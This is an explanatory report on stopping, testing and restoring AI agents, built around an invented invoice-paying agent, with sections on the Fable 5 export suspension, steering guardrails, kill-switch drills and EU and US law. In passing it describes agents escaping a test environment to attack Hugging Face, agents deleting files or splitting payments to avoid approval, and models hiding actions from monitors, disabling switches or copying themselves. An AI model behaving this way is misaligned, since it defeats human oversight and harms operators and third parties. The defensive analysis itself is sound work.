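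Anthropic objected that the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but the remedy was fairly small. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes a single safety filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended on 30 June, 18 days after the order. Fable returned on 1 July, and soon afterwards to customers who used it through other companies' clouds.

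Customers lost the model without notice, but Anthropic's other models kept working. The Executive Brief's *US export order shuts off Anthropic Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that sessions in progress ended in errors and that new queries went to older models such as Opus 4.8. On 22 June, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5 Remains Suspended* (2026) advised companies to plan for the model to stay unavailable. After Fable returned, Anthropic still sent some routine coding tasks to Opus 4.8, and some users complained that the model had become worse.

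Fable had been available for only three days, so few companies can have come to depend on it. A company would find it much harder to lose a model it had relied on for a year.

Switching automatically to an older model keeps a chatbot useful, but it is risky for the invoice agent because a model the company may never have tested would choose payments with the same credentials and €5,000 limit. The harness should therefore check which model answered each request and send any payment chosen by an untested model to a clerk.

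### What a second supplier solves

A company could have coped with the Fable suspension by using an older model from the same supplier. In an earlier dispute, in February 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the Defense Department and its partners could then no longer use Anthropic's products, so they would have needed a different supplier. A second supplier also helps if the first has an outage, raises its prices or goes out of business.

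Having a second supplier helps less against a government that has power over both. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A customer of both companies could have been without the newest model from either, though older models remained available. A model that a customer runs on its own computers is harder for anyone to withdraw, but the customer has to maintain it. Restrictions can also affect customers' own staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that AI developers and their customers need to consider whether they should have controls that check users' nationality.

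A second supplier doesn't help if the fault lies outside the model. If the approved list contains a fraudster, either model will pay them. If an invoice contains planted instructions, the second model may resist them, but it can't be relied on to do so.

Keeping the second model ready also takes work. The company has to test both models whenever either changes, adjust its instructions for each, and manage another key that it may have to revoke. This is probably worthwhile for an agent that pays out €960,000 a day, but not for one that drafts meeting notes.

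### Stopping or steering

Check Point, which sells security products, argues that organisations should rarely need to stop an agent, according to the Finnish technology site ETN. Check Point would stop an agent immediately and automatically if an attacker had hijacked it. But it thinks agents much more often cause problems by pursuing their task too single-mindedly and using the wrong tool or deleting files when something blocks them.

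For those agents, Check Point proposes *steering*. Software compares each planned action with the agent's original task. It allows safe actions, blocks dangerous ones and tries to offer a safe alternative. Terminating the agent would also end its useful work, such as a half-finished software migration. Check Point warns that if security tools interrupt work too readily, people will look for ways around them.

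In Check Point's own experiments, offering a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as plain blocking did, and agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did without protection. ETN does not give the figures, the number of tasks or the models used, and it stresses that the experiments were research, not tests of a commercial product. Check Point also has an interest in the result, so the experiments are weak evidence by themselves.

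*APEX* (2026) describes a system that works out what a task allows before the agent reads any untrusted content. In all 2,040 cases on one benchmark, the system blocked the call an attacker had planted, and in all but 11 the agent returned to the user's task after a single new plan. Under attack on the MCPTox benchmark, agents with APEX completed 75.52% of users' tasks, compared with 41.25% for unprotected agents, which often followed the attacker's instructions instead.

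Steering is harder when the guardrail blocks a call the user's task needs than when it blocks a planted call, which the task never needed. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested strict guardrails on agents' tool calls in seven kinds of work, using a version that also gave the agent feedback. Excluding medical tasks, where the guardrail had blocked patient registration, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 59.9% to 2.5%. But success on ordinary tasks with no attacker also fell, from 60.2% to 24.3%, and in finance it fell to zero. Feedback evidently can't help an agent finish a task if the rules block every workable way to do it.

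In Help Net Security's *Airlock Digital blocks unauthorized AI agent actions at the endpoint* (2026), the security company Airlock Digital claims that simply blocking an action can push an agent towards riskier behaviour. Airlock sells a steering product, but the claim is plausible because agents in the studies of tool choice did turn to more powerful tools after ordinary ones failed. Airlock also makes the much stronger claim that steering gets an agent to the right outcome on the first retry, but the announcement gives no test results for it.

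Even good steering would miss several of the invoice agent's likely faults. Paying a duplicate invoice looks like part of the task "pay what's due today". If a dishonest clerk sets the task, comparing the agent's actions with it won't catch the dishonesty. An agent may also act through a route that the steering software doesn't cover, as PocketOS's agent might have done with its stray token. In the Hugging Face attack, which ETN mentions as an example of an overzealous agent, many of the agents' steps might have looked like part of the task because OpenAI had asked them to attack software.

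Steering also depends on the model responding sensibly to advice. Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, accepts that steering and careful prompting help a lot, but argues that an exact layer of control outside the agent must limit what it can do. Amazon's toolkit Strands Agents uses both. It can give an agent corrective feedback and let it try again, and a separate policy on the tool gateway sets a hard limit for when steering isn't enough.

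A sensible rule would be to allow the invoice agent one retry. If the gateway refuses a payment because it exceeds €5,000, it can return an instruction to send the invoice to a clerk. If the agent tries to split the payment instead, the gateway should hold the invoice and pause the agent. If the agent tries to use an unknown credential, it should be isolated immediately, with no instructions on how to proceed, because someone else may control it.

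### When someone misuses the kill switch

A control that can stop a company's agents in seconds can also disrupt the company's work. An attacker who steals an administrator's login could stop the agents at month-end, and a careless employee could stop all 40 agents when only one is faulty. JetStream's *Stop One Agent* says teams often either shut down far more than they meant to or leave the problem running. JetStream sells a remedy, which includes a preview of what a stop will affect.

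An attacker may not even need a login if the stop is automatic. ServiceNow's feature disables an agent after too many activations on the same records, and someone who can edit those records could presumably trigger them deliberately. TechRadar describes a product from Trust3 AI that can stop an agent when its security score falls below a threshold, so an attacker could try to lower the score. These attacks appear to be mostly hypothetical so far, but they would take little effort to attempt.

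PointGuard AI, another vendor, advises companies to decide who can trigger a shutdown and under which conditions. Such protections can also delay a legitimate stop. The delays below are rough estimates for the invoice agent.

| Protection | Delay to a legitimate stop | Payments made meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Recording who stopped what, and alerting managers afterwards | None | None |
| A separate login for restarting agents | None | None |
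| A screen that lists what will stop | About 15 seconds | At most 1 |
| A login that also needs a code from a phone | About 30 seconds | At most 1 |
| A second person's approval | 2 to 10 minutes | 2 to 10, worth €4,000 to €20,000 |

Only the second person's approval takes much time. Pausing the invoice agent doesn't require it, because a mistaken pause costs €500. One person should also be able to pause all 40 agents immediately, with a second person confirming the pause afterwards. A mistaken group pause could halt the whole business, but if the invoice agent is already paused and the other 39 are paying invoices just as fast, waiting ten minutes for approval would let another €780,000 go out. If nobody confirms the pause within ten minutes, the system should call the next manager and keep the agents paused.

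A fraudster might also stop the agent to reach the clerks who replace it. The clerks are in a hurry, out of practice and expecting urgent invoices. The payment system should limit them to the same approved list and stored bank accounts as the agent. They should still phone any supplier whose account number has recently changed, even if that makes a payment late.

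## Testing the kill switch and restoring access

The invented company pauses its invoice agent about 44 times a year, so somebody would soon notice if the pause stopped working. Stopping a hijacked agent also means revoking every key, cutting off the server and phoning the bank. The company might go years without doing any of that, and in that time the procedure could stop working without anyone noticing. An administrator might rename the agent's role while the revocation script still looks for the old name, a team might add a third sub-agent and forget to put it on the stop list, or the employee whose phone receives the emergency login code might leave the company.

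None of these changes affects payments. If the payment tool broke, 60 suppliers an hour would go unpaid and some would complain. But everyday work doesn't depend on the full stop, so the company will discover a fault in it only during a drill or an emergency.

### Two emergency switches in use

Cloudflare and Google both used prepared emergency switches in 2025, and both had large outages. Neither outage involved an AI agent.

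Cloudflare filters traffic on its way to customers' websites. On 5 December it was changing the filter to protect them from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so engineers turned off the tool's rules with a kill switch. Cloudflare (2025) writes in its post-mortem that staff followed the standard procedure and that it had used this switch in several earlier incidents. But nobody had used it on an "execute" rule, which runs a further set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but the next piece of code failed when it tried to read the rule's results, which didn't exist.

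The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves, and their sites returned errors for up to 25 minutes. The fault in the code had gone unnoticed for many years. The failure spread within seconds because the system that carried the order could reach every server that quickly. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes after the change, and engineers reversed the change 21 minutes after that.

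Google's outage began with a new feature in Service Control, the software that checks customers' requests against their quotas. Google installed the feature region by region from 29 May, but the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, so the gradual installation never tested it. According to Google's incident report, which Willison (2025) quotes, a policy with blank fields reached every region within seconds on 12 June, and Service Control crashed everywhere.

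Google had prepared a "red button" to turn that part off. BTW Media's *One policy every region* reports that engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, had the button ready to deploy after about 25, and finished deploying it after about 40. Most regions recovered within two hours, but an overloaded database slowed recovery in one American region, according to Google Cloud's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025). Customers waited about an hour for the first public notice, partly because Google's system for sending notices relied on the same cloud.

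### What carries over to an agent

Cloudflare's switch had worked before, but that did not show it would work on a new kind of rule. Similarly, the invoice agent's 44 pauses test one block at the tool gateway, but not whether the company can stop a sub-agent halfway through a task. Google's button worked, but it wasn't in place when the fault began. With the same delay, an invoice agent making one payment a minute would pay out €80,000 in 40 minutes, €50,000 of it before anyone could press the button.

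Both outages also show that a change applied everywhere at once can cause failures everywhere. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, considers the lack of a gradual rollout the most embarrassing part of Google's outage. Cloudflare (2025) describes a plan, "Code Orange: Fail Small", that gives priority to introducing settings as gradually as software. A company with 40 payment agents could likewise stop one, wait ten seconds for confirmation and then stop the rest. In an emergency, about €13,000 would go out during that wait, so it's better to find such faults in a drill.

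One of Cloudflare's remedies would be wrong for payments. If a component receives a corrupt settings file, Cloudflare wants it to return to a known good state or let traffic through unchecked. That keeps websites online, but a payment gateway that lost its list of stopped agents and let everything through would allow those agents to make payments again.

We can't tell from these outages how often kill switches fail, because companies rarely publish a post-mortem when one works. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on the reliability blog Surfing Complexity, still strongly supports kill switches because systems always end up behaving in ways nobody expected. An AI agent might also look for a way around the switch, which nothing in Cloudflare's or Google's software was doing.

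### A drill on the invoice agent

A useful drill resembles a real emergency but can't lose the company money. The company adds a test supplier to the approved list, using a bank account the company owns, and sends the agent small invoices from that supplier. It holds genuine invoices until the drill is over.

Before starting, the testers list every credential the agent and its sub-agents can use. Slides from Amazon Web Services suggest what to look for, including roles, keys, service accounts, delegation tokens and services that trust one another. The testers also make the conditions awkward. The agent has just received a new token, three payments are on hold until 15:00, and a fresh run will start at 14:30 unless the stop prevents it. The results might look like this:

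| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:10:00 | The finance manager orders a full stop while a payment is on its way to the bank |
| 14:10:02 | The gateway confirms that it is refusing the agent's calls |
| 14:10:20 | The operating system freezes the agent and two sub-agents |
| 14:12 | A tester tries a copy of the agent's token on another computer, and the gateway refuses it |
| 14:15 | The treasurer's forecasting program, which shares a key with the agent, loses access |
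| 14:25 | The third sub-agent is still reading purchase orders |
| 14:30 | The scheduled run does not start |
| 15:00 | The payment system releases the three payments on hold |
| 15:10 | The third sub-agent is still working, and the testers end the drill |

The gateway's log suggests that the agent stopped within two seconds of the order to stop, but the payment system's log shows that the system accepted the agent's last payment 50 minutes after the order. Testers should therefore get the time of the last accepted action from the logs of the systems that received the agent's requests.

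They then compare the bank statement with the payment system's records. The payment that was on its way at 14:10 should appear once in each.

Later drills can also test the people, for example by giving the order at 3:00 on a Sunday, when the finance manager's phone is off and the identity service is down. A tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an invented incident, takes fewer resources. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) describes one in which a data scientist finds bias in software for detecting faked videos, just as a government needs to know whether a video is real. A discussion like this can reveal that nobody has the bank's night-time number, but not that the revocation script uses an old role name.

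Staff confidence is a poor substitute for a drill. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* cites a survey by WanAware, a monitoring software vendor. Nine in ten of the IT leaders surveyed were confident of finding and removing rogue agents, but just 26% expected to know within minutes what effect those agents had had.

### What to measure

Four measures cover most of what the company needs to know from a drill.

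| Measure | Definition | Result in this drill | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to last action | Time from the order until any system last accepts an action by the agent, its sub-agents or its queue | 50 minutes for payments, and over an hour for the sub-agent | Under a minute |
| Share covered | Agents and sub-agents stopped, divided by those running | 3 of 4 | All |
| Access left over | Credentials that still work when the drill ends | 1, the third sub-agent's token | None |
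| Wrong stops | Healthy programs that the stop interrupted | 1, the treasurer's program | None |

A high percentage can make coverage sound better than it is. A company that stops 38 of its 40 payment agents has covered 95% of them, but the other two still pay out €240,000 an hour. The count of running agents should come from network records and cloud bills as well as the official register.

Wrong stops matter outside drills too. *AI-IRS*, a framework for AI incidents from Japan's AI safety institute, warns that an organisation that can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend much more than necessary. But a company shouldn't reward managers for having no wrong stops, because they could achieve that by never stopping anything.

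The testers could also time how long it takes to list every credential the agent can use, and to tell the clerk's own actions from those the agent took in the clerk's name. Lebanon 24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* attributes this idea to an expert at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security. An investigator needs both the list and the distinction before deciding what to revoke.

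### What a run of clean drills proves

After fixing these faults, the company runs 30 monthly drills and the switch works every time. It might still fail fairly often.

If the switch fails with probability *p* on each use, the chance of *n* clean drills in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. By the same rule, the error rate could still have been as high as one in a thousand after 3,000 clean test invoices.

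| Clean drills | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed with monthly drills |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% (the shortcut gives 30%) | 10 months |
| 30 | About 10% | 2.5 years |
| 100 | About 3% | Just over 8 years |
| 300 | About 1% | 25 years |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but the drills alone can't show that. All the drills in the count also have to use the same switch, the same kind of target and similar conditions, so strictly speaking, a new version of the gateway means starting the count again. The company could run 30 automated drills overnight on a copy of the agent. This would catch many errors, but the results would apply only to the copy.

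### How often to run a drill

The formula above treats each use of the kill switch as an independent trial. But a switch that works today can break next month when someone renames a role, and it then stays broken until the next drill, so the time between drills also matters.

Suppose the switch breaks silently at an average rate of λ times a year, and the company tests it every *T* years and repairs whatever it finds. The average chance that the switch is broken when somebody needs it is:

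1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*), or about λ*T*/2 while λ*T* is small

The shortcut works because λ*T* is roughly the chance of a break between two drills, and on average a break happens about halfway through the interval. If the switch breaks once every two years, λ is 0.5 per year. The chance that the switch is broken when needed is then about 2% with monthly drills and 21% with yearly drills. For yearly drills, the shortcut gives a slightly high 25%.

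Under this model, the 30 clean monthly drills are slightly more reassuring, because each drill tests the switch at the end of a month, when it has had the longest time to break, while an emergency comes mid-month on average. The 10% upper bound falls to about 5% for an emergency at a random time.

More frequent drills cost more. Suppose each drill costs €1,000 in staff time and late payments, and a fraudster hijacks the agent once every two years. If the switch fails, the company needs two more hours to stop the agent by other means, which costs €300,000 at the hourly limit of €150,000.

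| Time between drills | Chance the switch is broken | Yearly cost of drills | Expected yearly loss from a broken switch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.5% | €52,000 | €700 | €52,700 |
| One month | 2.1% | €12,000 | €3,100 | €15,100 |
| Two months | 4.1% | €6,000 | €6,100 | €12,100 |
| Three months | 6.0% | €4,000 | €9,000 | €13,000 |
| One year | 21.3% | €1,000 | €32,000 | €33,000 |

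The cheapest interval between drills is about √(2*c*/(λ*rL*)) years, where *c* is the cost of a drill, λ is the number of times the switch breaks a year, *r* is the number of emergencies a year and *L* is the loss if the switch fails in an emergency. Here that is almost exactly two months. The company can only guess λ and *r*, but the square root reduces the effect of a wrong guess. If the switch breaks four times as often as expected, the best interval only halves.

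Running more drills doesn't help with a part that no drill tests. If such a part breaks on average once in ten years, there is a 39% chance that it will break within five years, however often the company tests the rest. The Cloudflare bug was worse because it was there from the start. The company should also run a drill after any change to the gateway, the agent's role or its sub-agents, since those changes cause many of the breaks.

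A drill can do damage. Cloudflare broke customers' websites by turning off a testing tool, even though the tool itself had no effect on them. A company running an agent should try each new kind of stop on a copy of the agent first, and then on the live agent at a quiet time.

### Restoring access after a stop

After a real stop, suppliers are waiting and managers want the agent back, but they should not restart it too soon. In July 2026, OpenAI resumed its evaluations two days after shutting its agents out of the package server, and the agents soon reached the internet again.

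Rebuilding a system can destroy evidence, so investigators should copy everything first. According to National Law Review, the US agencies' October practices call for keeping the agent's environment and its logs, including records of blocked actions, which show what the agent was trying to do. The agencies also want people to verify the key facts and models from a different family to cross-check them, since a related model might repeat the same mistake.

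Next, the company cancels every credential the agent could have read, even if no log shows the agent used it. It should give new credentials only to the rebuilt agent, because anything still hidden in the old system could copy them. Keys issued by other companies take longer to find. Lebanon 24 reports that a leak at OpenCode, which runs a coding agent, exposed users' keys for model providers such as Anthropic and Google. OpenCode said 1.4% of users of its hosted service were affected, and some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. The account's owner has to cancel such a key with the provider that issued it, and may not know it has leaked.

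Engineers then rebuild the harness and tool settings from copies they have verified. They also replace the agent's memory, because if it contains a malicious instruction from an invoice, even a clean harness would pass that instruction back to the model. The safest choice is an empty memory or a copy from well before the incident.

Finding the cause can be slow because a model may respond differently each time. If a fault appears in one run out of 20, investigators would need about 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They can test the new controls more easily by sending the recorded payment requests through the gateway and checking that it now refuses the wrong ones. The October practices recommend this kind of replay.

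Before the agent resumes, the company checks the monitors, logs, network restrictions and permissions, and runs a drill on the kill switch. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies specifically include the shutdown mechanism in these checks. The company can then return access in stages:

| Stage | What the agent may do | When it moves to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read and match invoices | The drill succeeds and the gateway refuses the replayed payments |
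| 2 | Propose payments for a clerk to approve | The clerks have checked 300 in a row without finding an error |
| 3 | Pay up to €1,000 alone, once every five minutes | Five working days have passed without a wrong payment |
| 4 | Pay up to €5,000 alone at its usual speed | |

After 300 correct proposals in the second stage, the 95% upper bound on the agent's error rate is about 1%. Two clerks can check these proposals in under two days if they spend five minutes on each. The agent can lose at most €96,000 a day in the third stage, compared with €1 million in the fourth. After a false alarm, the agent can return directly to the fourth stage once a clerk has confirmed that the batch was sound.

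Investigators won't always find the whole cause of a fault. They may know, for example, that the agent misread one supplier's credit notes but not why. The company might restart the agent anyway, with a clerk approving every payment to that supplier. The two managers who authorise the restart should write and sign a record of what remains unexplained, how much it could cost and when they will review the decision. If the fault returns in three months, their successors will know that someone accepted the risk and on what evidence.

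### The US agencies' key practices

NIST published the ten voluntary practices with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) on 16 October 2026. The text uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI because a recent executive order requires federal agencies to use that term, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, but they must be intended to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. A near-miss is an event that fell short of an incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

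If the invoice agent splits a €7,000 bill to avoid a clerk's approval, that probably counts as a control incident, because it defeats human oversight. The definition leaves out many ordinary mistakes, probably including paying a duplicate bill that passes every rule.

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, especially unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. The agencies expect such agents to find and exploit badly configured systems often. They recommend drills, outside auditors and attacks on the controls by both people and AI systems, but with AI used only where a stray action couldn't harm critical systems. Senior leaders must be satisfied that the risk is acceptable before a run starts or resumes. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* adds that in severe cases, operators should suspend the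 training or testing of similar agents until the safeguards are stronger.

If an incident happens during training, the developer must recover without reinforcing the behaviour that caused it or making that behaviour harder to detect. For example, penalising a model whenever a monitor raises an alarm might teach it to continue the behaviour without triggering the alarm.

The Mitiga executive who complained in TechRadar about unmonitored identities and tokens also argues that the practices neglect the organisations that agents harm. His complaint about identity is partly right. The agencies tell operators to revoke the credentials an agent accessed and refer to separate guidance on protecting tokens, but an operator could monitor every layer on the agencies' list and still not record who granted which token. BeyondTrust's expert considers identity the strongest part of the practices, though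 he also thinks investigators will struggle to tell during an incident whether an action was uninstructed.

The practices ask operators to notify organisations whose systems an agent compromised, and to share timelines and transcripts with their responders, but this helps only once the operator knows what its agent has done. For several days in July, Hugging Face was dealing with stolen credentials and damaged trust in its systems without knowing whose agents were responsible. Guidance for an organisation in that position would have to cover which logs to keep, how to recognise an agent's activity, and whom to call at the AI companies.

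NIST plans to update its general guidance on incident response, and one possible part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The duplicate invoice would fit better there, because it breaks no security control but still costs the company €1,850.

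## What the law requires and what organisations can do in practice

The US agencies' ten practices are voluntary, and at the start of December 2026 probably no law in force specifically requires the invented company to be able to stop its invoice agent. The company still has more general legal duties. For example, invoices from self-employed suppliers contain personal data, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires the company to protect that data with security appropriate to the risk.

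Banks and other financial firms in the EU have a more explicit duty. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required them to allow only the access to their systems and data that approved work requires. This is close to a legal duty of least privilege, and it applies to agents as well as employees.

### Trading firms already need a kill switch

The clearest law on stopping software comes from securities trading. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, covers investment firms that trade by algorithm. Under Article 12, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the exchanges it is connected to. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, which lets it cancel the orders from one source without cancelling the rest.

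Other articles require firms to limit the price, size and number of orders before they go out. Staff must monitor trading as it happens, and automated alerts must reach them within five seconds of an event. Compliance staff must either have access to the kill switch or be able at any time to reach someone who does. Firms must also review their systems every year.

The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, focuses on stopping bad orders before they reach the market. The SEC adopted it in 2010 for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them. A broker's systems must reject orders that would exceed a credit or capital limit, have an implausible price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker generally has to control these checks itself, and its chief executive certifies them every year. The rule does not explicitly require a button that cancels all orders.

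A legal duty to have controls doesn't guarantee that they work. Knight Capital was already subject to this rule when its faulty program ran in 2012, and the SEC later fined the firm $12 million for violating it.

### Why an order is easier to cancel than an agent's action

An unexecuted order is only an offer. A firm that offers to buy 1,000 shares at €20 doesn't own them until a seller accepts. The exchange lists the offer under a reference number, lets the firm cancel it with a standard message and confirms whether the cancellation worked. A firm with orders on five exchanges has to cancel them on each one.

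Even in trading, cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades. A firm that has bought shares by mistake has to sell them at whatever price it can get. This is a compensating action, like refunding a wrong payment.

Most of an agent's actions, like completed trades, are hard to undo. An email reaches its recipient in seconds, and a deleted file may be gone at once. The systems an agent uses have no common cancel message, and some have no way to cancel at all. Usually nobody keeps a single list of everything the agent has started. Other people may also have acted on the result, as when a supplier ships goods because a payment arrived.

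A company can add a delay before its agent's actions take effect, so that they can be cancelled like orders. If the payment system held every payment for ten minutes, about ten payments, worth €20,000, would be waiting at any moment, and the kill switch could cancel them all. Few suppliers would notice the delay. Railway's 48-hour window for reversing deletions does much the same for data. A delay is less useful for an agent that answers customers in a live chat, where they expect quick replies.

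### Duties to come in the EU

The EU AI Act will require a way to stop AI systems only if it classifies them as high-risk. These include systems used in hiring, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts. Paying supplier invoices is not on the list, so the requirement probably doesn't apply to the invoice agent. It probably would apply to an agent the company used to rank job applicants.

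Article 14 covers how the developer, which the Act calls the provider, designs a high-risk system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must allow the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

Article 14's reference to a safe state is useful, because a stop that leaves a payment half-recorded might not qualify. But the article doesn't mention credentials, queued jobs or sub-agents, so a provider could argue that a button ending the main process is enough, even if the agent's token still works. Technical standards may settle this, and the EU postponed the duties partly because those standards were not ready.

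Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. In the hiring example, signs that the agent was rejecting older applicants because of their age could trigger this duty, but a financial loss to the company alone probably would not.

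The deployer must also keep any logs it controls for at least six months, more than twice the 72 days that Anthropic's false police tip went undetected. Breaching either article can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act generally exempts systems already in use when its duties start, unless someone later changes their design significantly. Developers often replace an agent's model, so it could matter a lot whether a new model counts as a significant change.

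### The US House bill

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. It is aimed at the companies behind the most powerful models. It covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

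A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would have to consider graded ways to stop a system, including slowing it, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version.

The secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would carry out the order, and Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the department would get no direct access to the company's servers. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, though this would not suspend the order, and it could also go to court. Defying an order could cost the company $20 million a day.

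In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower because the secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred. But it also covers incidents that caused no harm, such as a model hiding an action from a monitor. Only one type of incident requires harm, which is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or costs at least $100 million.

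The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a system's weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore questions whether the bill would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The exclusion arguably wouldn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. But the model's unreleased status would still be a problem, since the bill covers technology that a company offers to others.

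The hypothetical company would have no duties under the bill, though the developer of its model might. An order to shut down the model would not revoke the invoice agent's token or cancel its queued payments, so the company would still need its own kill switch.

### The Senate bill and the present status of both

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave companies to decide whether to stop their AI systems. On 16 September, Kennedy tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any senator can block, but Senator Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

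| | AI Kill Switch Act (House) | AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Companies above the thresholds for computing cost and revenue | Companies that sell advanced AI models in the United States |
| What must be stoppable | The model, users' access and individual accounts | The model |
| Who may order a stop | The company, or the secretary of Homeland Security after an incident | The company |
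| Status | In the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026 | Blocked on 16 September 2026 |

The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy's Bill To Mandate AI 'Kill Switches'* reported that Paul had "officially killed" the bill. His objection blocked only the quick way to pass it, and Kennedy could still seek an ordinary vote. But the day before, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, cited Associated Press interviews in which senators of both parties expected no AI legislation to advance.

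Lieu wants the House to pass his bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it, but his position will be stronger because he will join the leadership of a Democratic majority. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) also report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Moran will help lead a new cross-party group on AI safety. They describe voters' interest in AI policy but say it is still unclear what Congress will do about it.

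The invented company would probably learn more from another proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members announced in September. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the act would ask NIST to develop ways to find and control agents. The guidelines would cover tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do, which are all tasks for companies that use agents.

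### Would a government kill switch help?

Lieu argues that AI systems now act as well as answer questions, and that the government needs clear authority and a process for shutting down dangerous ones. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 through export controls supports the second point, because Anthropic says it received no specific reasons. Lieu's bill would give companies a defined way to appeal and Congress a report on each order, but it would not prevent a future government from using export controls again.

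In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it "very unlikely" that the government could immediately use such a law to solve cyber intrusions. The Hugging Face attack supports his view, because it had been over for a week when OpenAI linked it to its own agents, too late for anyone to order OpenAI to stop them. The bill's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is also too long to help contain a fast attack.

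This is a good objection to relying on government orders, but it is weaker against requiring companies to maintain a working stop, because a developer that notices a fault could use the stop without waiting for an order.

Thierer also worries about a "false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the legal minimum and doing no more. The bill gives some grounds for this worry because it does not require regular drills. It requires companies to maintain the ability to stop a model and the government to check after an order. A company could formally meet these requirements with a switch that has never stopped a busy system. The department could reduce this risk by using its rules to ask companies for drill results.

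Paul objected over coverage, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks first, and Kennedy replied that another study would mean more delay. The House bill's thresholds largely address Paul's concern, because few companies earn $500 million from a single AI system. But they also exclude smaller companies whose agents could do serious damage with the wrong permissions.

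Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models may resist shutdown by hiding their motives, disabling the switch or copying themselves to other computers. A switch outside the model's reach addresses some of these risks, but a developer cannot use its own switch to stop a copy on somebody else's server or a model it has published for anyone to download. The bill tells the department to consider how a company makes its model available, but does not solve that problem.

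### Rules and guidance elsewhere

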